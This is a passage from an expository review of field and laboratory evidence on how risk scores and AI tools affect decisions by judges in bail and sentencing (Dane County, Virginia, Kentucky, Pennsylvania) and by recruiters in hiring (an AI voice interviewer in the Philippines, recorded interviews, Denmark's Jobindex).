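Ben-Michael and Imai reanalysed a slightly updated version of the same data with a method that doesn't need this assumption. They began with how often the judge agreed with the tool, including the cases in which the judge never saw its recommendation:

| | Judge had no score | Judge had the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 54.1% | 57.3% |
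| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Judge chose signature bond, tool cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Judge chose cash bail, tool signature bond | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Total agreement | 69.9% | 75.5% |

The judge agreed with the tool in 75.5% of cases with scores and 69.9% of cases without them, so seeing the score raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the cases with scores could wrongly conclude that the tool guided most decisions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges with the score followed it 70% of the time, which appears to be the rate for the cases without it. Overall use of cash bail stayed at about 25%, because the score increased it for some people and reduced it for others.

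Ben-Michael and Imai then asked whether the extra agreement made the decisions more accurate. They counted cash bail as correct for someone who would have missed court or committed a crime on a signature bond, and as a false positive for someone who would have done neither. The score did not significantly change the judge's error rate, either overall or among women, men, white people or non-white people. The judge also did not get better at recognising which recommendations to override.

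The researchers also estimated how the tool would have done by itself. It never decided a case alone in the trial, so the data give only a range of possible answers. Even so, the tool alone would have required cash bail from substantially more people who didn't need it than the judge did. They also gave the same recorded facts to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asked it to decide. It too was harsher than the judge and produced more false positives.

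Whether a harsher tool is worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For missed court dates, the judge did better than the tool alone if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date. For violent crime, the judge did better if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a violent crime. Many people would put this last ratio much lower, and at lower ratios the data don't clearly show whether the judge or the tool did better.

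The best policy Ben-Michael and Imai could find was to show the judge the recommendation only when the violence flag was set and the other scores were fairly high. Compared with never showing it, this policy would have reduced the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point.

Their data covered about 40% of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported the final results to the county. The score changed decisions modestly. For example, among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But the score had no significant effect on new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities.

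Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with very different scores missed court at similar rates. Cash bail itself may also have little effect on behaviour. They estimate that the type of release changes whether a person misbehaves for only about 5% of arrestees. If that is right, even a perfect score could hardly have reduced crime. It also means that many decisions counted as correct under Ben-Michael and Imai's measure prevented nothing, because the person missed court or reoffended despite the bail.

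The experiment may also have underestimated the effect of the scores, because the same judge decided cases with and without them. The judge could have learned from the scores which facts to take seriously, and then applied this to the cases without scores. Comparing the two groups of cases would not measure that part of the effect.

### An AI interviewer for customer service jobs

The largest hiring trial tested software that conducts interviews. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, which recruits staff for other companies. The trial randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent called Anna, or a choice between the two. Anna told applicants at the start that it was an AI, and followed the same interview guide as the human recruiters. Human recruiters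 made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardised test.

Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a person, although the company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The difference is about 10 more offers per 1,000 applicants, or 12% more. Applicants assigned to the AI were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay for at least a month. These figures include everyone assigned to the AI, even the 5% who ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI and the 7% whose interviews had technical problems.

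The extra starts came mainly from the extra offers. People accepted offers at about the same rate in both groups, and those who accepted after an AI interview were 6% more likely to start. Multiplied together, the 12% increase in offers and the 6% higher chance of starting give roughly the 18% increase in starts that the trial found. The additional hires stayed at least as long, which suggests that recruiters had not simply become less choosy. In a later version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that hired workers were no less productive.

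It is less clear why recruiters made more offers. The AI covered more topics on average and was slightly more likely to conduct a comprehensive interview (42% against 39%), so it may have given recruiters better information. But when a recruiter conducted the interview, the same recruiter always assessed it, whereas recruiters saw only a record of the AI's interviews. They also gave the AI's applicants fewer low scores and relied more on the language test when assessing them. Some of the increase in offers could therefore come from separating the interviewer from the person who decides, and an employer might achieve that part without AI by having one recruiter assess another's interviews.

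In a survey, 3.30% of applicants reported gender discrimination after an AI interview, compared with 5.98% after a human one. This measures how people felt they had been treated and doesn't show whether women's chance of an offer changed relative to men's. Applicants found the AI less natural to talk to but were equally willing to recommend the company. Of those who had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and they had lower test scores than those who chose a person. If an employer offered this choice and then compared the two groups' results, the AI would look worse than it is.

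eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that recruiters took about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as their own. Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to PSG after the study ended. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, and the company had no role in the analysis.

### Recorded interviews for technology jobs

Applicants' responses were much less encouraging in another trial. For *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned most applicants to a recorded interview, in which applicants answered questions online without an interviewer. Smaller groups had a live online interview with a person or no interview.

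About 85% of applicants continued when there was no interview, compared with roughly 68% when there was a live interview and 40% when there was a recorded one. Recorded interviews also put off the most qualified applicants, and women were 5.1 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, Avery and colleagues found that people were reluctant because they believed that employers invite more candidates to recorded interviews, which makes the competition stiffer, and that the process is unfair.

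Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool then scored the same 1,019 completed interviews. The AI scored women and racial minorities underrepresented in technology higher than the recruiters did, and scored men and white and Asian applicants lower. Shortlisting by the AI's scores would have raised the share of women by over 10 percentage points and the share of applicants from those minorities by over 7 points. An employer that adopted the whole system could therefore lose women at the interview stage and offset some of that loss at the scoring stage. A bias audit of the scores alone would miss the women who never finished the interview.

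A year later, Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting who had a job and how senior it was. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, clustered in a narrow range and depended too much on the answer to the first question. The researchers could follow applicants whether or not this employer wanted them, so their test largely avoids the selective labels problem.

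But having a job is different from doing it well. Most Fortune 100 companies use the same AI tool, according to Avery and colleagues. If some of the applicants later got jobs at companies that scored them with that tool, its scores would predict employment partly because they helped determine it, whereas the recruiters' scores had no such influence.

The trial compared AI scores with human scores but didn't test what recruiters do when they can see the AI's scores. *Better Together* (2025) takes up that question. In one of its two field experiments, employers advertised four real jobs and invited all 4,323 applicants to an AI interview, which 1,108 completed. The experiment then randomised what information recruiters saw about those 1,108 people. Everyone in the comparison had already done the interview, so any difference between the groups has to come from what the recruiters read. A simpler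 trial that interviewed only half the applicants would mix that effect with another, because people who finish an AI interview may want the job more.

### Laboratory and field results compared

Advice about risk usually influenced people only a little in both settings. Participants in the laboratory changed 7% of their predictions, and the Dane County judge's agreement with the tool rose by 5.6 points. These are different measures, but neither is consistent with people simply doing what the software recommends. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges don't seem to rely too heavily on risk scores, and Stevenson and Doleac found that judges in Virginia often departed from the recommendation.

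Recruiters may rely on AI advice more than judges do, although no trial has compared the two directly. The experiments by Wilson and colleagues and by Dell'Acqua both suggest that people who screen applicants can rely on a tool too much. One possible reason for the difference is that a judge at a bail hearing considers one person at a time, with lawyers on both sides ready to object, while a recruiter may have hundreds of files and rejected applicants have no lawyer to object for them.

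Laboratory and field studies differ on whether a person or the tool does better alone. Green and Chen's participants did worse than the algorithm even when they could see its advice. In Dane County, the tool alone called for unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge had information that the tool lacked, while laboratory participants usually have only the facts the algorithm uses, so they lack the main advantage a person could have. The studies also tested different tools, and their measures differ because Dane County's recommendations depended on a local choice about how cautious to be.

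Skeem and colleagues found a 30-point swing between the poorer and richer defendant, while the final results from Dane County showed no change in racial disparities. Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Skeem and colleagues studied poverty, and the Dane County reports compare people by race and sex. The judges in Skeem's study were also passing sentence, where blame matters, whereas the Dane County judges were setting bail, which isn't supposed to punish anyone. The swing is probably smaller in practice, for the reasons Skeem and colleagues give, but nobody has measured it in a randomised experiment with real sentences.

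### From one site to another

A field trial measures the effect of one version of a tool in one place. Dane County's judge already gave signature bonds to three-quarters of arrestees, so there was less unnecessary cash bail to eliminate than in a county that demands bail from most people. Wisconsin also has no commercial bail bond companies, which elsewhere lend people the money for a fee. The formula that turns PSA scores into recommendations includes local policy, so another county using the same nine-question score could give its judges different advice. Griffin and colleagues are running further trials elsewhere to test their two explanations.

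The two interview trials show that a result about "AI interviews" may carry over poorly to other settings. Only 5% of applicants in the Philippines refused to talk to the AI, but recorded interviews in the United States cut the number who continued by more than half. The AI in the Philippines held a conversation, while the American applicants answered a list of questions alone. The jobs and the applicants' other options also differed. Neither trial shows how a voice agent would affect applications from American programmers.

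Software also changes faster than researchers can publish. Jabarian and Henkel's voice agent used a language model, a speech recogniser and a speech generator. A vendor can replace any of them without telling applicants, and a new model might ask better follow-up questions or understand some accents less well. The 12% increase in offers may therefore not hold for versions other than the one they tested.

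### No trial at sentencing

There seems to be no randomised trial of a risk score or a chat model in real sentencing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed research on bail, sentencing and parole up to 2025 and found only one field trial on judicial decisions, the one in Dane County. Their search wasn't exhaustive, but such a trial would be hard to overlook. The evidence on sentencing comes from experiments with invented cases, such as the one with 340 judges, and from studies of court records.

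A trial at sentencing would be feasible where judges already receive scores, since a court could leave the scores out of a random half of the files, much as Dane County did. The results would be harder to interpret than those of a bail trial, because a judge who jails a low-risk defendant for a serious crime hasn't necessarily made an error. A trial could still measure whether scores change the length of sentences, whether they widen the gap between poorer and richer defendants, and how many people in each half reoffend after release. Measuring reoffending would take years, because some defendants would first have to serve their sentences.

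## Court records before and after risk scores

Some states introduced risk scores at sentencing on a known date and kept records of sentences from before and after, so researchers can compare the two periods without a randomized trial. Virginia's records are the best studied. Stevenson and Doleac used them to examine whether the score changed sentences, and whether those changes reduced imprisonment or crime.

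### What Virginia changed in 2002

The 1994 law that abolished parole in Virginia also lengthened sentences for violent crime. To free prison beds for violent offenders, the state set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail or prison and told the new Sentencing Commission to identify them. The Commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and built a point scale to predict a new felony conviction within three years of release. It tried an early version in six court circuits and launched a revised one statewide on 1 July 2002.

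The scale applies to people convicted of a drug offence, theft or fraud if they have no violent conviction and the guidelines recommend jail or prison. The points depend on the offence, sex, age, job, marital status and criminal record. Being under 30 adds 13 points, more than the nine added for five or more earlier jail or prison terms.

If the total is below a cutoff, the official ticks a box labelled "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" on the cover sheet. A judge who wants the exact score has to look for it in the worksheets. Diversion can still mean time in custody, because someone facing prison counts as diverted if the judge orders a shorter term in jail.

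Most felony convictions in Virginia come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors can see the score while they negotiate. Prosecutors may therefore account for part of what looks like judges' response to the score.

### People just above and just below the cutoff

Suppose the official ticks the box for everyone who scores 20 or less. People with 20 points and people with 21 are almost alike, but only the first group gets the tick. If sentences rise gradually with the score and then jump between 20 and 21, the tick is the most likely cause. Economists call comparing people just above and just below a cutoff *regression discontinuity*.

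The method would fail if officials lowered the scores of people they favoured, because the two groups would then differ in other ways. Stevenson and Doleac looked for differences in sex, race, age, offence and criminal record, and found none.

The tick did influence sentences. People just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people just above it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The published study's online appendix reports a gap in sentence length of 1.75 months in the first two years, when the average sentence was 10.7 months.

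Judges often didn't follow the tool's recommendations, though. They diverted 44% of the people it recommended for diversion and 16% of those it didn't. According to Stevenson and Doleac's earlier brief, the strictest judges diverted only about 20% of low-risk offenders, while the most lenient diverted almost 70%. In a survey of Virginia judges, half said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% relied mainly on their own experience, and one judge likened using the score to visiting a psychic.

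Some judges may have had no programmes to send defendants to. Other research suggests that Virginia judges divert more low-risk defendants in counties that offer an alternative such as mental health treatment. But diversion rates were also low in many of the state's most populous counties, so a shortage of programmes does not fully explain the low rates.

Incarceration rates can differ on either side of the cutoff even if the reform didn't reduce the total number of people incarcerated. Suppose judges used to incarcerate 800 of every 1,000 eligible people. The tool now recommends 500 of every 1,000 for diversion, and judges incarcerate 77% of those 500 (385 people) and 83% of the other 500 (415 people). The rates differ by 6 percentage points, but judges still incarcerate 800 people in total.

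### Eligible and ineligible defendants, before and after

Stevenson and Doleac measured the score's overall effect by comparing defendants who were eligible for it with those who weren't, before and after the state adopted it, a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the incarceration rate for eligible people fell from 80% to 79%, while the rate for ineligible people fell from 70% to 67%. Without the score, the eligible rate would probably have fallen by 3 points too, to 77%. It fell only to 79%, so the score seems to have raised it by 2 points.

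In Virginia, the score did not detectably change the overall incarceration rate. By a rough calculation from the published estimates, it can't have lowered the rate by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Officials scored only about 70% of the people who appeared eligible, so the effect on people with scores could be somewhat larger, but it would still fall far short of the legislature's goal.

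Sentences became about 7% shorter for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted risk and about 10% longer for the fifth with the highest. Virginia had designed the tool only to reduce sentences, but judges seem to have treated an unticked box as a reason to be harsher.

Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that moving jail time from low-risk to high-risk people reduced crime, although it ought to, even if the total stays the same. Their main estimate is that the share of people convicted of a new felony within three years of sentencing rose by about one percentage point. By the same rough calculation, a fall of more than about 0.3 points is unlikely. The 2018 bail simulation predicted a fall of up to a quarter, which here would have meant at least 3 points, but it concerned a different decision and mostly counted missed court dates.

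In a before-and-after study, the effects of another reform can look like effects of the tool. Virginia's Commission records every change to sentencing policy, so other reforms are easier to check for there than in most states. The only one that coincided with the score gave officials easier access to juvenile records, and it applied to both eligible and ineligible defendants. The two groups' sentences had also followed similar trends before 2002, and prosecutors don't seem to have changed how many people they charged with eligible offences.

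Selective labels are less of a problem here than in a test of the tool's accuracy, because Stevenson and Doleac counted new convictions from the day of sentencing, including for people who spent part of the three years in prison. The count therefore reflects crime prevented by imprisonment, which is one way a risk score is supposed to reduce crime. They could compare total reoffending under the two policies without guessing what prisoners would have done if free. When they counted from release instead, new convictions rose by 1.6 points, a statistically significant increase. New felony charges showed no clear rise, so the increase in convictions is not enough to conclude that the score caused crime.

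### Younger and Black defendants

The score made sentences harsher for defendants under 23. Compared with older defendants, they became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, and their sentences grew by about 12%. Stevenson and Doleac estimated in a simulation that the increase in incarceration would have been 15 points if judges had always followed the tool. Judges prevented most of that increase by diverting young defendants more often than older ones with the same score and guideline sentence.

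The score's effect on racial disparities in sentencing is less certain. Among people with the same guideline sentence, white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be classified as low risk, mainly because of differences in earlier incarceration, employment, sex and marital status. Yet the score didn't detectably widen the racial gap in sentences across the state, probably because judges already sentenced Black defendants more harshly before the score was introduced. The 2019 estimates don't rule out an increase of up to 12% in Black defendants' sentences relative to white defendants'.

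The gap did widen in courts where the tick made the most difference. Black defendants' chance of incarceration there rose by about 4 percentage points, and the length of their sentences by about 17%, relative to white defendants. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, but judges were also more lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

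This result is notable but tentative. Stevenson and Doleac identified the responsive judges by the size of the gap at each judge's cutoff, which partly reflects chance, and those judges may differ from others in ways unrelated to the tool. The rise in incarceration was also not statistically significant at the usual 5% level, though the rise in sentence length was.

The study appeared in a journal in 2024, and some of its figures had changed since the 2019 working paper:

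| | 2019 working paper | Published version |
|---|---|---|
| Share incarcerated | No detectable change | Up 1.0 point, not significant |
| New felony conviction within three years | Up about 1 point, significant | Up 0.8 points, not significant |
| Incarceration of under-23s relative to older people | Up 4 points | Up 4 to 5 points |
| The same, if judges always followed the tool | Up 15 points | Up 8 to 16 points |
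| Incarceration of Black relative to white defendants, if judges always followed the tool | Up 3.7 points | Between down 2 and up 3 points, not significant |

The published estimate of reoffending becomes statistically significant again when the analysis covers six or eight years instead of four. No version of the main estimate shows a fall in reoffending, so the conclusion is the same.

The range for the actual change among under-23s comes from varying the years covered and the comparison group. The wider ranges in the last two rows come from different definitions of following the tool. Incarceration falls by 19 points if every low-risk defendant avoids both jail and prison, but by only 7 if those facing prison get a year in jail instead. In one of the four versions, it rises by 5 points. According to the 2024 abstract, strict adherence would have meant less incarceration but longer sentences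 for young people. The finding about longer sentences is much more robust than the finding about less incarceration.

### Why reoffending didn't fall

Courts' leniency toward young defendants is probably part of the explanation. Age is one of the best predictors of reoffending, so a court that won't lock up many 20-year-olds gives up much of the crime reduction expected from using risk scores.

Incarceration reduced crime among people near the cutoff, even if it also made them more likely to offend after release. People just above the cutoff served longer sentences than people just below it, for no apparent reason other than the cutoff itself. They were 8 percentage points less likely to face a new felony charge within three years, and still 6 points less likely within seven. The effect could have been different for people with much higher scores.

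The tool may have given judges little information. It is old and crude, but Stevenson and Doleac's own machine-learning model was barely more accurate. Both predicted reoffending to some extent, with rates about 14 percentage points higher in the riskiest tenth of people than in the safest tenth. But even the machine-learning model explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. A judge who has read a defendant's criminal record may already know most of what the score could add.

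Newer software with richer data might do better, but judges would still care about more than risk. Stevenson and Doleac also saw no change in incarceration, racial disparities or reoffending when the Commission revised Virginia's tool in 2013 and dropped employment and marital status, so there is little reason to expect much from further revisions. A chat model that argued for a particular sentence in fluent prose would be a much bigger change, and we can't reliably predict how judges would respond to it from how they responded to a tick on a form.

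Judges also lost interest in the tool over time. The gap at the cutoff was largest in the first two years, shrank in the third, and was too small to distinguish from zero in most later periods. Judges diverted 45–50% of low-risk defendants in the early years but only 35–40% by 2017. Training and novelty may explain the early enthusiasm, or judges may have tried the tool and found it unhelpful. An evaluation that stopped after two years would have overstated the tool's lasting influence.

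### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Kentucky had used some kind of pretrial score since the 1970s, but inconsistently. From June 2011, a new bail law required judges to consider the score. The law also made release without money bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could still decide otherwise.

If judges had always followed the default, the release rate for these defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points. According to Stevenson and Doleac, the actual rate rose from 63% to 67%, and within a couple of years it was lower than before the reform. Some judges released more than 70% of these defendants without money bail, and others released almost none.

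The Intercept (2020) reported a more impressive figure, a 13-point increase in the share of people released without posting bail in the months after the law took effect. Both figures can be right. A defendant who would once have paid $500 to leave jail, and now leaves without paying, adds to the second figure but not to the first. Keeping the $500 matters to him, but it doesn't reduce the number of people in jail.

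Kentucky's records also let researchers separate the effect of a risk score from the effect of a recommendation, which most studies can't do. Judges there could already see the scores before June 2011, but got recommendations only afterwards. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses this change to compare low- and moderate-risk defendants with high-risk defendants, who never got a lenient recommendation. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for the low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group.

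Part of that rise might have come from judges who had ignored the scores and now had to read them. To allow for this, Albright looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, so any jump in bail decisions must come from judges reading the label. Comparing the jump before and after the law suggests that judges were already using the scores in about 80% of cases. After this correction, the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for people near the high-risk cutoff. In the 2024 version, Albright had estimated 50%.

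Another check covers people facing minor charges who had no risk factors. A judge could easily see without software that they are low-risk, but the rate of lenient decisions for them rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a judge can share the blame with whoever wrote the recommendation if a released defendant commits a crime. Something similar may have happened in Virginia, which has a separate tool for sex offenders. That tool can only raise the upper limit of the recommended sentence, by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet after the state adopted it, incarceration for rape fell by 5 percentage points and sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made it easier to justify leniency. But shared blame can't be the only explanation, because Stevenson and Doleac report in *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk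 Assessment at Sentencing* that sentences for sexual assault rose sharply.

Other evidence indicates that recommendations influence sentences as well as bail. Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who studied cases where officials made arithmetic mistakes on guideline worksheets. They found that recommendations that were mistakenly too high or too low still affected the sentences.

In the 2024 version, Albright found that Kentucky's recommendations helped Black defendants less than white defendants with the same risk score, mainly because judges in places with more Black defendants were less likely to follow them. The racial gap in bail widened even though the software treated the two groups identically.

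A later Kentucky programme released low-level arrestees automatically, without bail. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the programme cut total hours in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the effect on rearrests was small and not significant. These arrestees faced less serious charges than many in the 2011 reform, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, an automatic rule has an obvious advantage over advice that judges can ignore.

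Discretion doesn't always defeat a reform. New Jersey adopted a risk score as part of a wider bail reform, and its jail population fell sharply. Stevenson and Doleac point out that the state's governors appoint its judges, and that two successive governors supported the reform. Because the score was only one part of the reform, nobody can tell from the total drop how much of it the score caused.

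### Whether overrides improve decisions

A judge who overrides a tool may have information the tool lacks or may be making a mistake, and counting overrides doesn't show which. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tried to tell the two apart using 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. They counted a release as a failure if the defendant missed court or was arrested again before the case ended.

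Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge didn't look worse merely for being lenient. But the algorithm would release some people whom judges had detained. To estimate how those people would have behaved if released, the researchers used the fact that cases reached judges more or less at random.

Suppose the algorithm would release the 80% of defendants with the lowest scores. Some judges release 80% of that group, and 14% of those released fail. Others release 90%, and 15.5% fail. Extending this trend to a judge who releases the whole group gives a failure rate of 17%. If a judge also releases 80% of all defendants but chooses them herself, and 20% fail, her failure rate is 3 points higher than the algorithm's would have been.

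By this method, judges' overrides raised the failure rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% could have done better by choosing their overrides at random. Ten percent of judges beat the algorithm, so banning all overrides would also remove some good decisions.

The better judges were as experienced as the rest and overrode the tool about as often, but they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing the case of another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

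These results depend heavily on extending the line correctly. If Angelova and colleagues had assumed only that detained people's behaviour would fall somewhere between the best and worst possible, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%. They tried several other ways of extending the line and got similar results.

The finding may also apply only to courts that work very quickly. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. The Dane County judge had more information and imposed fewer unnecessary cash bails than the tool would have. The studies don't contradict each other, though, because Dane County's tool was also harsher than its judge, whereas Angelova and colleagues held the release rate equal.

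How often judges override a tool depends a great deal on what counts as an override:

| Place and decision | Recommendation | Share of cases in which judges did otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, sentencing | Divert | 56% |
| Kentucky, bail | Release without money bail | 63% (median judge) |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Release | 12% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, bail | Detain | 54% |

Kentucky's judges appear to override risk scores far more often than the city's, at least partly because the two rates treat money bail differently. In Kentucky, setting money bail counts as an override even if the defendant pays at once. In the city, a defendant who pays and leaves counts as released, and judges had set money bail for 37% of the people released. Under Kentucky's definition, the city's override rate would be much higher.

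Agreement with a tool isn't proof of good judgment either. In a later paper, *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal. The rate of misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Kentucky's judges also face elections, and Virginia's need reappointment by the legislature every eight years. In countries where judges serve until retirement, they may respond to scores quite differently.

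### Mercy or error

Angelova and colleagues limit their conclusion to bail, where the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. A sentencing judge can also consider blame, the chance of reform and the effect on a defendant's family, so an override that looks like a bad prediction may be deliberate mercy.

Virginia's records fit this account fairly well. Judges' decisions to override the score did not track Stevenson and Doleac's alternative prediction of reoffending, as they should have if judges were seeing risks the score missed. Among people with the same score, judges were more likely to divert those who were young, female or unemployed. The law has long been lenient to young offenders, and every state has a separate juvenile justice system.

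A risk score can make it harder for a judge to show mercy to a young defendant. In work that Giving Compass summarises, Stevenson and Slobogin argue that the judge may see only the label "high risk", without learning that it is largely due to the defendant's age. His youth then counts against him in the score, and the judge may not realise that she should allow for it. Listing the points for age separately on the cover sheet would be a simple remedy.

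Not every override can be justified as mercy, though. The published appendix shows that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants with the same score, guideline sentence and judge. It is hard to name a legitimate aim that would account for this gap, but facts missing from the records might explain some of it. Judges' freedom to override the score, which protected young people, also let the gap persist.

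Written reasons would help distinguish mercy from bias, but Virginia doesn't collect them where they are most needed. A judge has to explain a sentence outside the guidelines. But a recommendation for diversion only widens the range of sentences that comply, so a judge who ignores it and orders the usual jail term is still within the guidelines and doesn't have to give a reason.

### Pennsylvania's unused tool

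Pennsylvania's legislature ordered a sentencing risk tool in 2010. The state's sentencing commission approved one in 2019 by seven votes to two, despite objections that its data were discriminatory and that it could increase the prison population, according to the Associated Press' *New risk-analysis approved for use by Pennsylvania judges* (2019). Courts had to use it from July 2020. The Regulatory Review's *Pennsylvania's Misguided Sentencing Risk-Assessment Reform* describes how the tool uses a defendant's sex, age and criminal history to predict whether they will be convicted again.

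By then the tool no longer recommended sentences. Under the Pennsylvania Code's *Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument standards*, courts use it to identify cases where the judge should get more information before sentencing. A study of the tool's effect on sentences therefore has to account for an extra step, in which the judge orders a report and then decides differently because of it.

That step seldom happens. Pruss interviewed judges and other court officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. They did so mainly because counties had their own habits about when to order pre-sentence reports, the commission had repeatedly changed the tool in response to opposition, and judges were poorly informed about it. These reasons mattered more than distrust of technology. The commission's first analysis also found no effect on sentencing.

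Interviews can't measure how often judges use a tool, but these agree with the commission's figures and help explain them. The null results in Virginia and Pennsylvania had different causes. Virginia's judges used the score in ways whose effects cancelled out, while Pennsylvania's mostly didn't use it, so a more accurate tool would have made no difference in Pennsylvania.

Stevenson and Doleac list Pennsylvania among the states that use risk assessment at sentencing. State rules (*204 Pa. Code § 305.2*) required the commission to study the tool's impact after its first year and to publish information on sentencing patterns, including by race. Without that requirement and the interviews, the tool would look like a success to outsiders.

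## Recruitment records from tools in use

Hiring records belong to vendors and employers, who rarely share them, whereas studies of sentencing and bail can draw on court records. The few studies that have used hiring records cover different stages, from a recruiter's first search to the day a new employee quits.

### Recruiters and an optional list in Denmark

Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also works as a recruitment agency. When an employer has a vacancy, a Jobindex recruiter searches a database of over 180,000 CVs and contacts usually 15 to 25 people who might suit the job. In 2023 the company added a tool that compares the job advertisement with each CV. Before the recruiter starts her own search, the tool shows her the 100 best matches, which she can use or ignore.

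Kaya and Bogers analysed 58,765 jobs that recruiters completed between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters contacted candidates about 1.35 million times, often approaching the same person about several jobs. They skipped the AI's list in 21,695 jobs. In the other 37,070 they looked at it first and could then search for more people.

Kaya and Bogers measured gender balance by dividing the share of women's CVs that recruiters chose each month by the share of men's. This is an impact ratio with men as the comparison group, so a ratio of 1 means recruiters chose women's and men's CVs at equal rates.

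| Who chose the candidates | Jobs | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone (its top-ranked candidates) | 58,765 | 0.70 |
| Recruiter alone | 21,695 | 0.81 |
| Recruiter who looked at the list first | 37,070 | 0.85 |
| of whom, candidates from the list | | 0.79 |
| of whom, candidates from later searches | | 0.88 |

The first row shows what would have happened if Jobindex had automatically contacted the AI's top candidates, as many for each job as the recruiter contacted. Kaya and Bogers suggest that the algorithm may have learned old biases from the years when recruiters could still see names and photos. They conclude that recruiters and AI together produce the fairest lists.

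### Did looking at the list help?

Recruiters chose when to look at the list, often based on the industry and how hard the job seemed to fill. Their choices can affect the ratio, which depends on the mix of jobs.

Suppose a database has equal numbers of women and men, and recruiters contact 20 people per job. For an electrician's job they contact 4 women and 16 men, and for a nursing job 14 women and 6 men. With five jobs of each kind, they contact 90 women and 110 men, a ratio of 0.82 women per man. With six electrician's jobs and four nursing jobs, they contact 80 women and 120 men, and the ratio falls to 0.67, although they still contact the same number of women and men for each kind of job.

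The published figures suggest that the jobs where recruiters looked at the AI's list differed from the jobs where they didn't. The AI made a list for every job. Its full lists had a ratio of 0.659 in the jobs where recruiters looked and 0.642 across all jobs, which by a rough calculation implies about 0.61 in the jobs where they didn't. The lists therefore differed by almost 0.05 before recruiters acted. The final results differed by 0.04 (0.854 against 0.813), so the choice of jobs could account for the whole apparent benefit of looking at the list. The paper's text gives the difference in final results as 0.063, which doesn't match its own ratios.

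The finding that recruiters chose more women than the AI did is more reliable, because it holds within the same jobs. Where recruiters looked at the list, the AI's top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 and the people recruiters contacted had a ratio of 0.85. Where they didn't look at it, the same rough calculation gives about 0.68 for the AI and 0.81 for the recruiters. The recruiters' choices were more balanced in both cases, by 0.14 and about 0.13.

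It isn't clear how they managed this, because Jobindex hides candidates' names, photos, birth dates and gender. Kaya and Bogers think recruiters may have aimed for diversity, perhaps unconsciously, but they would have had to guess each person's sex from the rest of the CV. They may instead have valued qualifications that the algorithm underrates and that were more common among the women.

Hiding gender also made it harder to measure. Jobindex stopped asking new users for it in September 2021. About 41% of CVs include a self-reported gender, and Kaya and Bogers inferred it from first names for another 36%, leaving 23% without one. The inference is probably a minor problem, since the method was about 99% accurate when it assigned a gender, and the trends were the same when they used only self-reported genders.

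A more serious gap in the analysis is that its figures for each occupation don't separate the jobs where recruiters looked at the list from those where they skipped it, a comparison that would show whether looking helped. Kaya and Bogers compared women and men within 87 job categories, and recruiters contacted women at a lower rate in 85% of them. The ratio of women's rate to men's was 0.59 for electricians and 0.73 in childcare, where most of the CVs are women's, but 1.39 for executives and board members. The mix of jobs therefore doesn't fully explain the overall shortage of women.

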